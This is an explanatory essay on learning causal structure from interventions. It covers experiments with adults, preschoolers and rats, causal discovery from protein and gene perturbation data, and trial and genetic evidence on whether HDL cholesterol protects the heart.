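If choosing a test helps people learn, it matters whether they choose well. Coenen and Gureckis (2015), in *Are Biases When Making Causal Interventions Related to Biases in Belief Updating?*, describe an earlier experiment they ran with Rehder. Participants saw two possible wiring diagrams for a computer chip and turned on one component to find out which was right.

In one problem, both diagrams had the same starting component. With lights in place of components, either green switches on amber, which switches on red, or green switches on both of the others directly. If each link works 80% of the time and no light comes on by itself, the probabilities are:

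| Test and result | Green → amber → red | Amber ← green → red |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on green: amber and red come on | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Turn on green: only amber comes on | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Turn on green: only red comes on | 0 | 0.16 |
| Turn on green: neither comes on | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Turn on amber: red comes on | 0.80 | 0 |
| Turn on amber: red stays off | 0.20 | 1 |

Four times out of five, turning on green gives a result that is equally probable under both diagrams. Turning on amber always gives some evidence, and if red comes on, that result rules out one of the diagrams. If both diagrams are equally likely beforehand, turning on green reduces the learner's uncertainty by 0.12 bits on average, and turning on amber reduces it by 0.61 bits.

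Many participants nevertheless chose the equivalent of green. Coenen and Gureckis call this a positive-testing strategy, in which people pick the component that should set off the most activity if one of the diagrams is right, without checking whether the other diagram predicts the same activity. In another problem, most participants avoided the most informative component, apparently because it could not switch on every component in either diagram.

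Not everyone favored positive tests. Coenen and Gureckis fitted a model that placed each participant between always making positive tests and always choosing the most informative test. In the earlier study, 47% of participants were closer to the informative end, compared with only 30% of the 121 people in a later experiment. On Ortega's two lights, forcing green on is just as informative as forcing it off, so choosing the positive test would not make the test less informative.

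People might choose such tests because they misjudge what the results mean. To check, Coenen and Gureckis told 61 online participants which component to turn on, then asked how likely each diagram was. Participants were usually accurate when the result was informative and every component in a diagram came on. But in a problem like the one in the table, the two diagrams predict equally often that all three components will come on. When this happened, many participants said that the starting component probably controlled the other two directly, apparently because they took seeing every component on as confirmation.

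In the experiment with 121 people, those who made this kind of error in their ratings were more likely to make positive tests. The experimenters manipulated neither tendency, so the correlation can't show whether misreading results leads people to choose poor tests or whether something else, such as lack of effort, causes both.

People can also adapt how many variables they change at once. Suppose 16 switches might control a lamp, and only one of them does. Testing the switches one at a time takes up to 15 tests, but turning on half of the remaining candidates each time finds the right switch in 4. If most of the switches worked, the lamp would nearly always come on when several were tested together, so the result would give little evidence about any one of them. In the experiments in *Testing one or multiple*, people usually changed one variable at a time when many of the candidates were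 real causes. When few were, people were more likely to test several at once, although they sometimes still tested them one by one.

### Remembering and combining many tests

A single well-chosen test is rarely enough when a system is partly random. In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink (2015) had 79 online participants work out the causal links in five systems of three circles, with 12 tests per system. Before each test, participants could fix any circles on or off. Circles left alone came on by themselves 10% of the time, and each causal link worked 80% of the time. Participants could redraw their best guess after every test, and they earned money for each pair of circles they got right in their final guess.

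The five systems had 15 pairs in total, and each pair could have a link in either direction or none. Someone guessing would get about 5 pairs right, and a whole system right 3.7% of the time. Participants got an average of 9.0 pairs right and 34% of the systems completely right. Many scored near chance and many near the maximum, with fewer in between.

Bramley and colleagues wondered whether the low scorers had forgotten their earlier tests or had not understood the task. They gave 60 new participants a button that brought up a reminder of what to do, and half of them could also see a record of all their tests on the current system. Participants with only the reminder scored an average of 11.1 pairs, and those who also had the record scored 12.1. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, though many people scored so high that there was little room for improvement. So confusion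 about the task probably explains many of the low scores in the first experiment.

In both experiments, when the first circle caused the second and the second caused the third, many participants mistakenly added a direct link from the first to the third. In the first experiment, 20 people drew the chain correctly and 18 added the extra link. Even among the 30 people who could see their past tests, 18 drew it correctly and 8 added the link.

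This mistake is easy to make because turning on the first circle usually brings on both of the others, whether or not the extra link exists. If the second circle has come on, the third comes on with probability 0.82 in the chain and 0.964 with the extra link, so seeing all three on favours the extra link by a factor of only 1.18. Turning the first circle on while holding the second off is a much better test. The third then comes on with probability 0.1 in the chain and 0.82 with the extra link. Seeing it come on favours the extra link by a factor of 8.2, and seeing it stay off favours the chain by a factor of 5.

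Someone who assumes their action caused every change that follows it would also draw the extra link, because the third circle usually comes on after they turn on the first.

Simulated ideal learners started by turning on one circle at a time, much as a positive tester would. Later they began holding one circle off while turning on another. After six tests, they chose this kind of controlled test 37% to 51% of the time, depending on whether they aimed to maximize their pay, their chance of being completely right, or the information they gained.

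Bramley and colleagues then fitted several models to people's choices. In the model that best described the successful participants, a learner chooses tests for their information, forgets much of the evidence from earlier tests, and prefers structures close to the ones already drawn. This last preference can make up for some of the forgetting. A Bayesian learner can discard old data after each update because the posterior contains everything it needs, but even for three circles the posterior has a probability for each of 25 possible structures without loops. A person's latest drawing is a rough substitute for those 25 numbers. Someone who is slow to change it keeps some of the information from tests they have forgotten, but may also keep an early mistake.

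### Systems that do not reset

Most of these experiments started afresh on every trial, with the lights off again or a new chimpanzee in place of the previous one. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues argue in *Intervening in Time* that this suits the standard theory of causal graphs better than ordinary life, where events run together and people have to decide when to act as well as what to do.

Suppose someone takes a pill for a headache at noon and another at one o'clock, and the headache goes away at half past one. The second pill relieved it if the pills take half an hour to work, but the first did if they take an hour and a half. To treat the two pills as separate trials, the person would have to wait until the first had left the body before taking the second, and would need some idea of how long that takes. Medical researchers face the same problem when they decide how soon after a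 treatment to measure its results. Bramley and colleagues point out that choosing such a schedule already requires a good deal of causal knowledge.

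## Experiments with children and rats

The adults in these experiments could read instructions, and most had probably learned at school what an experiment is. Preschool children haven't had those lessons, and rats have no language. Experiments with both can help show whether people need instruction or language to distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it.

### Two gears and a switch

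In *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007), preschoolers faced a problem much like Ortega's box of lights. Their toy had a switch and two interlocking gears, for example a yellow one and a green one. Both gears spun when the switch was on and stayed still when it was off. A hidden control let the experimenter choose how the toy worked. Yellow could drive green, green could drive yellow, the switch could drive each gear separately, or neither gear could spin without the other. Nobody can tell these four cases apart by watching the toy while both gears are in place.

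Taking a gear off the toy forces it not to spin, much like holding a light off. With the switch on, the four structures then predict different results:

| How the toy works | Green gear when yellow is removed | Yellow gear when green is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow drives green | Still | Spins |
| Green drives yellow | Spins | Still |
| The switch drives each gear separately | Spins | Spins |
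| Each gear needs the other | Still | Still |

The first two rows match the two causal directions in the box of lights. The third has a common cause, like the hidden timer, but this one is visible. The toy is deterministic, so each result has a probability of 1 or 0 under each structure. Removing one gear rules out two of the four structures, and removing the other leaves only one. By contrast, one trial on Ortega's box gave a likelihood ratio of only 3/2.

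Seventy children aged three and a half to five and a half took part, 54 of them in the main test. Each child saw three pictures with explanations such as "Yellow makes green go", because four pictures had been too many in a pilot study. The experimenter tested the toy with each gear removed in turn, then asked the child to pick the picture that showed how the toy was working. Each child did this for two of the structures, and a guess had a 1 in 3 chance of being right.

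| How the toy worked | Children who chose the right picture |
|---|---|
| Yellow drives green | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Green drives yellow | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| The switch drives each gear separately | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Each gear needs the other | 29 of 34 (85%) |

In each group, between 55% and 60% of the children were right both times, compared with 11% for guessing.

Time order may explain some of the adults' success, but the children couldn't have relied on it. Both gears started at the same moment, and the experimenter removed gears only while the switch was off, so no child saw one gear stop when the other came off. A simple rule such as "spinning gears push and still gears don't" would have given wrong answers for the last two structures.

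The other 16 children saw the same gear movements with the switch hidden. They did no better than chance, and on each trial half of them chose the picture in which each gear needs the other. Schulz and colleagues explain that, with the switch hidden, a gear might have been still because the switch was off. But the switch had to be on whenever a gear spun. When yellow drove green, the yellow gear spun alone, which was impossible in both of the other pictures offered. An ideal learner would therefore have chosen correctly without seeing the switch, but only 6 of the 16 children did.

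In a related study that Schulz and colleagues describe, another 36 children saw both gears spin together and then saw only one tested alone. They couldn't use this evidence to say which gear was the cause. If one gear must drive the other, a single test is enough, because a gear that spins alone isn't the driven one. So preschoolers can choose between causal structures when they see the full set of results, but miss some conclusions that follow from part of it. The experiments also don't show how preschoolers would do with a partly random system like Ortega's box.

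### Predicting the result and playing with the toy

Schulz and colleagues also reversed the problem by showing 16 children a picture of how the toy worked, then asking whether each gear would spin if it were alone on the toy with the switch on. This task is closer to what the adults did when they predicted the effects of injecting a substance into chimpanzees. A child had to be right about both gears, which happens a quarter of the time by guessing. For each of three of the four structures, 8 of the 16 children were right. For the fourth, in which the switch drives each gear separately, 7 were right, which was not reliably better than chance. Two children were right about all four structures.

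In both experiments, an adult decided what to test. In a third experiment, 40 children played with the toy for up to five minutes, alone or in pairs, and tried to find out how it worked. Six of the 12 children who played alone tested a gear by itself in each position. The proportion was higher among children who played in pairs (22 of the 28), perhaps because two children try more things than one.

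Some children produced the evidence they needed but still chose the wrong picture. Of the 18 children who had fully tested a toy where one gear drove the other, 7 chose the right picture, 1 chose the opposite direction and 10 chose the picture where neither gear drives the other. When neither gear drove the other, 9 of the 10 children who had fully tested the toy were right. The gears in this experiment were identical, so many children may have expected them to work in the same way and favoured the symmetrical picture whatever they saw. Still, 7 of the 8 children who chose a direction chose the right one, so they had learned something from their own interventions.

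Older children appear to choose better tests. In *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* (2016), children aged five to eight intervened freely on a three-variable system whose structure was either a common cause or one of two chains. From the age of six or seven, they could use the results to identify a chain. According to a Bayesian model, their interventions became more informative with age, and children whose interventions were more informative tended to give more correct answers.

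These results suggest that children can draw conclusions from a well-chosen experiment some years before they can reliably design one. The comparison is rough because the gear toy had fewer parts and the preschoolers who did best had an adult run the tests for them.

### Rats that press a lever and hear a tone

The children hadn't needed lessons in designing experiments, but they did need language to understand the pictures. *Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006) used a task without language. The rats learned one causal structure by observation and then, in effect, had to predict from it, whereas the children had chosen between structures. So even if rats reason causally in this task, it gives no evidence that they can use an intervention to decide between rival causal hypotheses.

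*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes the procedure. Over six days, hungry rats experienced each of three pairings 24 times: a light followed by a tone, the same light followed by sugar water, and a noise while sugar water was available. For some rats, the tone and the noise were swapped. The experimenters then put a lever in each cage for the first time. When one rat pressed its lever, a ten-second tone played in its own cage and in the cage of a second rat, whose lever did nothing. The second rat therefore heard the tone at the same moments without producing it. The experimenters counted how often each rat put its nose into the food trough.

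Rats searched for food less when they had produced the tone than when they had merely heard it. With the noise, there was no reliable difference.

To see why this fits causal reasoning, suppose that a light comes on in one minute out of ten. A tone follows the light half the time, and food independently follows it half the time. Neither comes without the light. A rat that hears the tone can infer that the light came on, so the probability of food is 1/2. If the rat produced the tone itself, the factor P(tone | light) no longer applies, and the tone gives no evidence about the light. The probability of the light is still 1/10, so the probability of food is 1/20. The noise, on this analysis, causes the food directly, so food should follow whether the rat hears the noise or produces it.

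In the actual training, the light led to either the tone or the food, never both, so a learner who kept track of every trial would expect no food after the tone. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011), in *Rational Rats*, reply that after a few trials, rats connect the tone and the food through the light and ignore that the two never occur together. The rats did search for food when they heard the tone, which supports this.

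A second difficulty is that the light was off during the test, as Bowers and Timberlake (2018) point out in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*. In the example above, a rat that knows the light hasn't come on should expect no food, whether or not it produced the tone. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that the rats might have treated the light, tone and food as effects of an unseen cause. The prediction would then hold, but the experimenters hadn't set out to teach the rats that structure.

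As with the switch on the box of lights, ordinary conditioning gives the right answer if it takes the lever press into account, so the rats didn't need to treat their own actions as special. Similarly, someone who has just rung their own doorbell doesn't take the chime as a sign of a visitor, because they already know what caused it. In a companion paper, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) note that the original study treated a lever press like any other possible cause.

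The evidence for the effect was fairly thin at first. The experiment began with 32 rats but ended with usable data from 23, and the difference between the tone and noise results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second experiment, with 40 rats, compared this training with training on a chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. In a chain the tone causes the light, so producing the tone shouldn't reduce the expectation of food. But while the tone was playing, rats that had produced it searched less overall, and the two kinds of training didn't differ reliably. The predicted difference appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when rats trained on the chain should have expected food. Even then, the rats trained on the chain searched no more than the rats that had learned the common cause and produced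 the tone themselves. Their searching may have been too low to fall much further.

### Whether the lever got in the way

A simpler explanation is that a rat busy with a lever has less time to search a food trough. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated both experiments and recorded lever pressing while the sounds played. Rats searched for food less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more.

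Blaisdell and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2006. They answered that rats that produced the noise still searched at a high rate, and that rats with working levers pressed them about as often as rats whose levers did nothing. But Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, object that the original data didn't show, for every condition, how many presses occurred while a sound was playing. Two rats can press equally often in half an hour even if only one presses during the tone.

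Blaisdell and Waldmann then looked for a direct trade-off between pressing and searching. Among rats that had produced the sounds, those that pressed more didn't search reliably less, in either Blaisdell and Waldmann's own data or the 2009 replication. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems, because an energetic rat may do more of both. As Dwyer and Burgess argue, competition between pressing and searching has to produce a difference between conditions, but not necessarily between rats in the same condition.

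The more serious disagreement is about the results. In the replication of the first experiment, rats reliably searched less when they produced the sound themselves only if that sound had accompanied food directly, the reverse of the 2006 finding. Causal reasoning can't explain the replication, because it predicts that rats will search less after producing the tone but not after producing the sound that accompanied food. Competition between actions can't explain the original result, because it predicts less searching after both. Blaisdell and Waldmann say they have found the original pattern in several experiments and don't know why the replication differed.

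Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012), in *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, reported three more experiments that went against the causal explanation:

- Rats searched less when they had produced the sound with a new lever, whether they had learned a common cause or a chain. The reduction should have appeared only with the common cause.
- When rats had already learned that the lever could produce the sound, pressing it no longer reduced their searching. A rat that knows the lever causes the sound has a particularly good reason not to infer the light.
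- After common-cause training, rats searched more when another signal that predicted the sound came first. That signal should have explained the sound and reduced their expectation of food.

A simpler kind of learning might therefore explain the results. On an associative account, an animal learns which events go together without representing what causes what. Dwyer and Burgess mention new simulations in which an existing associative model reproduced results like those of Blaisdell and colleagues. They cite the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that researchers shouldn't attribute a behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. But they acknowledge that the model combines many mechanisms, which makes it hard to say which explanation is simpler.

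The two kinds of explanation may be compatible. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, rats learned to produce a harmless sound, and the experimenters then paired that sound with an unpleasant event. The rats then avoided producing the sound, unless the event was no longer unpleasant or the sound no longer predicted it. They had combined what they learned by acting with what they learned by observing, and the paper argues that associations can support this kind of causal reasoning.

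### What the rats did before pressing

Bowers and Timberlake tested both explanations more closely with 20 rats, ten that produced the tone and ten that only heard it. They recorded searching, lever contact and movement around the cage throughout the test and analysed searching in two-second steps. As before, rats that had produced the tone searched the trough less while it played than rats that had only heard it.

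But the same rats had searched the trough more than the others in the ten seconds before the tone, which neither a lower expectation of food nor competition from the lever predicts. During the tone, their searching fell below its usual level, whereas a rat that had merely stopped expecting food should have returned to that level. They also spent at least as much time at the far end of the cage as the other rats, which is hard to explain if the lever was keeping them busy.

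Bowers and Timberlake think pressing the lever is part of a sequence of feeding behaviour. A hungry rat searches the trough, then grabs or bites the nearby lever much as it would seize prey, and searches less while it does so. Only rats that produce the tone hear it start at that point in the sequence. The best evidence for this sequence comes from the other ten rats, whose levers did nothing. They too searched more before touching the lever and less just afterwards, even though no tone followed to change their expectations.

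This experiment used only the common-cause training, so it can't explain why the 2006 rats responded differently to the tone and the noise. Bowers and Timberlake reject the claim that these rats reasoned from a mental map of causes, but they don't conclude that rats can't reason about causes.

Waldmann and Dwyer, from the two sides of the argument, have since co-written *Beyond the Information (Not) Given* (Gasalla, Figueroa and colleagues, 2024), which compares associative explanations with the idea that rats represent uncertainty. It concerns extinction, where a signal stops being followed by its usual outcome, so it doesn't settle the argument about the lever and the tone. Settling it would take an experiment that reproduces the difference between the tone and the noise while recording, second by second, what the rats do at both the lever and the trough.

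## Evidence from cell biology and medicine

Ortega designed his box and the psychologists built their toys and cages, so somebody always knew which variable caused which. Researchers who study human cells or the bloodstream have no known answer to check their conclusions against. They can intervene with chemicals, gene editing and drugs, but they rarely know everything that an intervention affects.

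### Scoring data that mix observations and interventions

Cooper and Yoo (1999), in *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*, gave a rule for scoring a causal graph on both kinds of data. For each case, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the variables given their direct causes, leaving out the probability of any variable the experimenter set. This rule applies the step from the two-lights example to every row of a data set.

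The probabilities are usually unknown, so the method averages over them, using counts of how often each variable took each value. The rule then means leaving a case out of a variable's counts if somebody set that variable. Cooper and Yoo illustrate this with 11 cases, which we can restate in terms of the lights:

| What the experimenter did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing (5 cases) | Both on twice, green only once, red only once, both off once |
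| Forced green on (1 case) | Red on |
| Forced green off (1 case) | Red off |
| Forced red on (2 cases) | Green on once, off once |
| Forced red off (2 cases) | Green on once, off once |

Red matched green in both cases where somebody set green, but green matched red in only two of the four cases where somebody set red. The data have a probability of about 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ if green causes red and 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ if red causes green, so they favour "green causes red" by a factor of 2.2. If the analyst treats all 11 cases as undisturbed, the factor is exactly 1, because the example's priors are symmetric between the two directions.

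Cooper and Yoo tested the rule on data simulated from ALARM, an expert's model of problems that can arise during anaesthesia. They used 29 pairs of variables in which one affected the other and nothing affected both, and assigned a prior of 1/3 to each causal direction and to "no link". The table shows the average probability that the method still gave to the two wrong hypotheses.

| Observed cases | Experimental cases | Probability of the wrong hypotheses |
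|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 500 | 0.300 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.365 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.209 |

Observational data alone did slightly worse than no data, because 11 of the links were so weak that the method tended to mistake them for no link. But when combined with experiments, observational data helped by ruling out "no link".

### Signalling molecules in immune cells

In the simulated experiments, the interventions set their targets perfectly. Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, used chemicals to intervene on real human immune cells and looked for the causal graph that best fitted the measurements. They measured 11 signalling molecules, mostly proteins, in thousands of single cells under nine conditions. Two conditions used only general stimulants, which activate the whole cell. The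 other seven each used a chemical aimed at a particular molecule, five with inhibitors and two with activators.

The reasoning about direction is the same as for the lights. If inhibiting protein X lowers the levels of both X and protein Y, while inhibiting Y lowers only Y, then X is upstream of Y.

In the paper's illustration, protein X drives Y, which drives both Z and W. This graph has no v-structure, so measurements taken without intervening fit four graphs equally well, each starting from a different protein. Sachs and colleagues say the interventions let them determine the order of the connections.

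Their method found 17 arrows. According to *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data*, 15 were well established in the biological literature, and at least one study supported each of the other two. The method missed three known arrows and added no false ones. That is impressive, but the standard was the published literature, which may be incomplete or wrong.

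Not all of the chemicals were clean interventions on the measured molecules. One inhibitor affected the measured protein AKT indirectly, by blocking the unmeasured enzyme PI3K. Cells received the two activators alone, but cells that received inhibitors also received a general stimulant, so the two groups differed in more than one way.

### Hundreds of genes at once

Biologists can reduce the activity of hundreds of individual genes with a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, then measure how active the other genes are in each cell. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two such data sets to compare methods of causal discovery. One covers 622 targeted genes in K562, a line of leukaemia cells, and the other covers 383 in RPE1, a line of retinal cells. Each has about 163,000 cells, including about 11,000 in which no gene was targeted.

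Nobody knows the true graph, so Chevalley and colleagues held back a fifth of the cells and scored each method in two ways. For every arrow from gene A to gene B in a method's graph, they measured how far suppressing A shifted B's activity. A larger average shift is better. They also sampled pairs with no path from A to B in the graph and measured how often suppressing A changed B by a statistically significant amount. This false omission rate should be low, but chance alone would keep it at about 5% even for a perfect graph.

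Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues found that methods given interventional data did no better overall than methods given only observations. The clearest comparison is between GES, which uses only observations, and GIES, Hauser and Bühlmann's extension of it to interventions. The table gives figures for these two methods and two others, taken from the published version of the study, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (2025).

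| Method | Uses interventions | Average shift, K562 / RPE1 | False omission rate, K562 / RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.160 / 0.148 | 0.185 / 0.136 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 / 0.144 | 0.182 / 0.137 |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 / 0.123 | 0.122 / 0.104 |
| Mean Difference (5,000 arrows) | Yes | 0.442 / 0.384 | 0.134 / 0.078 |

GIES gained almost nothing from the interventions. Mean Difference, in the last row, came out of a contest that Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) describe in *The CausalBench challenge*. It compares B's average activity in cells with A suppressed to its average in undisturbed cells, and draws arrows for the pairs with the largest differences. This simple comparison did far better than the older methods, which suggests that the interventions contained evidence those methods had failed to use.

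Chevalley and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. GIES and some of the other methods couldn't handle all the genes together, so the experimenters split the genes into groups and ran the methods on each group separately. A gene in one group could then be a hidden common cause of two genes in another, which these methods assume doesn't happen. Many of the methods also assume there are no feedback loops, although genes often regulate each other in loops. The measurements are noisy and include many zeros, some because a gene was inactive and others because the equipment missed its activity.

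Mean Difference picks pairs with large shifts in one set of cells, and the benchmark then rewards large shifts in other cells from the same experiment. Its high score therefore shows that the shifts are repeatable, which is good evidence that A affects B, but not that it does so directly. In a causal chain, Mean Difference would add a direct arrow from the first variable to the last, as many people did in the experiments by Bramley and colleagues.

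The benchmark also compares the arrows with databases of known interactions. In the 2025 version, on a scale from 0 to 1, GIES scores only 0.023 on K562, Mean Difference scores 0.168, and GRNBoost, which uses no interventions, scores 0.175. On RPE1, Mean Difference scores 0.240 and GRNBoost scores 0.069. This check isn't fully independent, because Chevalley and colleagues kept only the known interactions that also showed up as changes in the benchmark's own data.

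Suppressing a gene doesn't always work, so Chevalley and colleagues discarded cells in which the target was still more active than in the lowest tenth of undisturbed cells. This filtering could create evidence for the wrong direction, just as discarding trials where the switch had visibly failed could in the box example. If A is the target but B drives A, some cells will pass only because an unusual B made A low. The strict cut-off limits how many such cells get through. If suppression works in half the cells and all of those pass, it would have failed in only about one in 11 of the cells kept.

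Another contest entry, SparseRC, drops the arrows into a gene in cells where that gene was suppressed, as Cooper and Yoo's rule does. It scored below Mean Difference when all the interventions were available, but its score fell less when only a quarter of them were. On RPE1, its average shift fell from 0.308 to 0.265, while that of the 1,000-arrow version of Mean Difference fell from 0.712 to 0.431. Mean Difference can find a gene's effects only with an intervention on that gene, whereas a method that models the whole graph can use other evidence.

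### Simulated genes with a known answer

A benchmark with no known answer can't show whether the older methods failed because the idea behind them was wrong or because the data were difficult. To distinguish these explanations, Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, applied the same methods to simulated gene networks and then to data from real melanoma cells.

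In simulations of 10 genes without measurement noise, every method that used interventions beat GRNBoost2, which doesn't use them. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give more weight to drawing correct arrows than to finding all of them. AVICI, a neural network trained on simulated systems, scored 0.92; Mean Difference scored 0.80, GIES 0.76 and GRNBoost2 0.53. GRNBoost2 often drew arrows backwards, as one would expect of a method that ignores which gene was intervened on.

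With 40 genes in a more realistic network, GIES fell to 0.30. Realistic measurement noise made AVICI perform much worse, and with both 40 genes and noise, Mean Difference performed best. Interventions therefore separated the hypotheses under good conditions, but the larger network and noisier measurements made this harder.

The real melanoma data were harder still. When Sprengel and Velten ran the methods that could handle all 221 genes, no two of the resulting networks shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows. Two networks that differ so much can't both be mostly right. Mean Difference again scored highest on the tests based on changes after an intervention, but those tests are biased towards it in the same way as CausalBench's.

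Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure*, applied a new method to 788 genes at once, so network size alone may be less of an obstacle in future. Checking the arrows in such a network is still difficult, because there are too many possible pairs to test them all in the laboratory.

### Does HDL cholesterol protect the heart?

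In medicine, the question is often whether one variable causes another. People with more HDL cholesterol, the kind that high-density lipoprotein particles carry in the blood, have fewer heart attacks. HDL might protect the heart, or something else, such as exercise, might raise HDL and protect the heart by another route. Both hypotheses can fit the observations exactly.

If HDL protects, raising it should reduce the risk. If something else affects both, raising it should make no difference, and the ratio of risks with and without the intervention should be 1. We can estimate how strongly a result favours "something else affects both" with the formula

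exp([(x − p)² − x²] / 2s²)

where x is the natural logarithm of the reported risk ratio, p is the logarithm of the ratio that "HDL protects" predicts, and s is the standard error of x. For a 95% interval, s is the distance between the logarithms of its two ends, divided by 3.92. The formula assumes that the errors in x follow a bell curve.

#### Two drugs that raise HDL

The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In a trial published in 2007, doctors gave 15,067 high-risk patients a statin and gave a random half of them torcetrapib as well. After a year, the drug had raised HDL by 72%. But the researchers stopped the trial early because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than on the statin alone. Major cardiovascular events were 1.25 times as frequent in the torcetrapib group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.44.

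Suppose "HDL protects" predicts a ratio of 0.80 for such a large rise, a cautious guess given how strong the observed correlation is. The formula then favours "something else affects both" by about 2.7 million to 1. That number isn't believable because the result doesn't fit either hypothesis. If neither HDL nor anything else about the drug has an effect, the ratio should be 1, and the observed 1.25 is more than three standard errors away.

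Torcetrapib affected more than HDL. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that helps to control blood pressure. Rader (2007) thought these changes had probably added to the cardiovascular risk. The drug also lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 25%, which should have reduced the risk. Random assignment made the two groups of patients alike, but it couldn't prevent the drug from affecting the heart in ways that bypass HDL, so torcetrapib was not a clean intervention on HDL.

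To allow for this, we can suppose that the drug's other effects could plausibly have multiplied the risk by anything from one half to two. If we treat that as a 95% range and add its variance to s², the likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 million to 1.8. Torcetrapib clearly harmed these patients, but the trial gives little evidence about whether HDL protects the heart.

Dalcetrapib, another drug that blocks CETP, came closer to changing HDL alone. In a trial published in 2012, 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency took either the drug or a placebo. HDL rose by 31% to 40% with the drug and by 4% to 11% with the placebo. LDL barely changed, and blood pressure was only 0.6 mmHg higher with the drug than with the placebo. The drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.16).

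Dalcetrapib raised HDL less than half as much as torcetrapib did, so we can take the predicted ratio to be 0.90 instead of 0.80. The result then favours "something else affects both" by a factor of 21, or about 6 if the drug's other effects could have changed the risk by up to 10% either way. This result is less dramatic than torcetrapib's, but it is stronger evidence about HDL because it has fewer other explanations.

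#### Genes that raise HDL

Some people inherit a gene variant that raises their HDL throughout life. Which variant a child gets from a parent is largely a matter of chance, so comparing carriers with non-carriers is a natural experiment. In 2012, Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene *LIPG* that about 2.6% of people carry. According to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*, the variant raises HDL by about 0.29 standard deviations and has no association with other risk factors. It therefore isolates the effect of HDL much better than torcetrapib does.

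*CANHEART* gives the predictions and results. In observational studies, people whose HDL is one standard deviation higher have 0.62 times the odds of a heart attack. If that whole difference is due to HDL, carriers, whose HDL is 0.29 standard deviations higher, should have 0.62 to the power 0.29, or 0.87, times the odds of other people. They had 0.99 times the odds. Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants into a score and found similar results. The table uses odds ratios for the genetic studies and treats the predictions as exact.

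| Evidence | Result (95% interval) | Predicted if HDL protects | Factor favouring "something else affects both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, if clean | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) | 0.80 | 2.7 million |
| Torcetrapib, allowing for other effects | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Dalcetrapib, allowing for other effects | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) | 0.90 | 6 |
| *LIPG* variant | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) | 0.87 | 11 |
| Score from 14 variants | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) | 0.62 | 25 |

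Suppose a cardiologist in 2006 gave odds of 9 to 1 that HDL protects the heart. Multiplying the factors for the two drugs and the *LIPG* variant gives about 110, so the cardiologist should end with odds of about 12 to 1 against. The score may draw on some of the same patients as the *LIPG* study, so it is safer to leave out its factor. The two drugs may also share a flaw, since both block CETP, but leaving out torcetrapib still gives odds of about 7 to 1 against.

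These odds apply only to the claim that HDL protects as strongly as the predictions assume. If HDL caused only half of the observed correlation, the *LIPG* variant should give an odds ratio of about 0.93, and the observed 0.99 counts against that weaker effect by a factor of only 1.6.

The genetic method did detect a causal effect for LDL, which suggests that it isn't simply bad at detecting causes. A genetic score that raised LDL by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 2.13 (confidence interval 1.69 to 2.69). The estimate from observational studies was 1.54.

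Other genes have given mixed results. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes a Danish study of people whose mutations in the gene *ABCA1* lowered their HDL by 17 mg per decilitre. In one of the study's cohorts, a reduction of that size was associated with 1.70 times the usual rate of heart disease, but the odds ratio for carriers of the mutations was only 0.93, with a wide confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.62. By contrast, *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* mentions two common variants that reduce CETP activity, raise HDL and are associated with less heart disease. Blocking CETP can also lower LDL, as torcetrapib did, so the benefit may not come from HDL.

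"HDL cholesterol" may also be too broad a variable. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* describes a genetic study that linked more cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles to lower risk, and more in large particles to higher risk. A blood test that adds them together can't show which kind a drug increased, so two drugs could raise HDL by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, and both results could be correct. Jørgensen and colleagues had a similar worry about summary variables.
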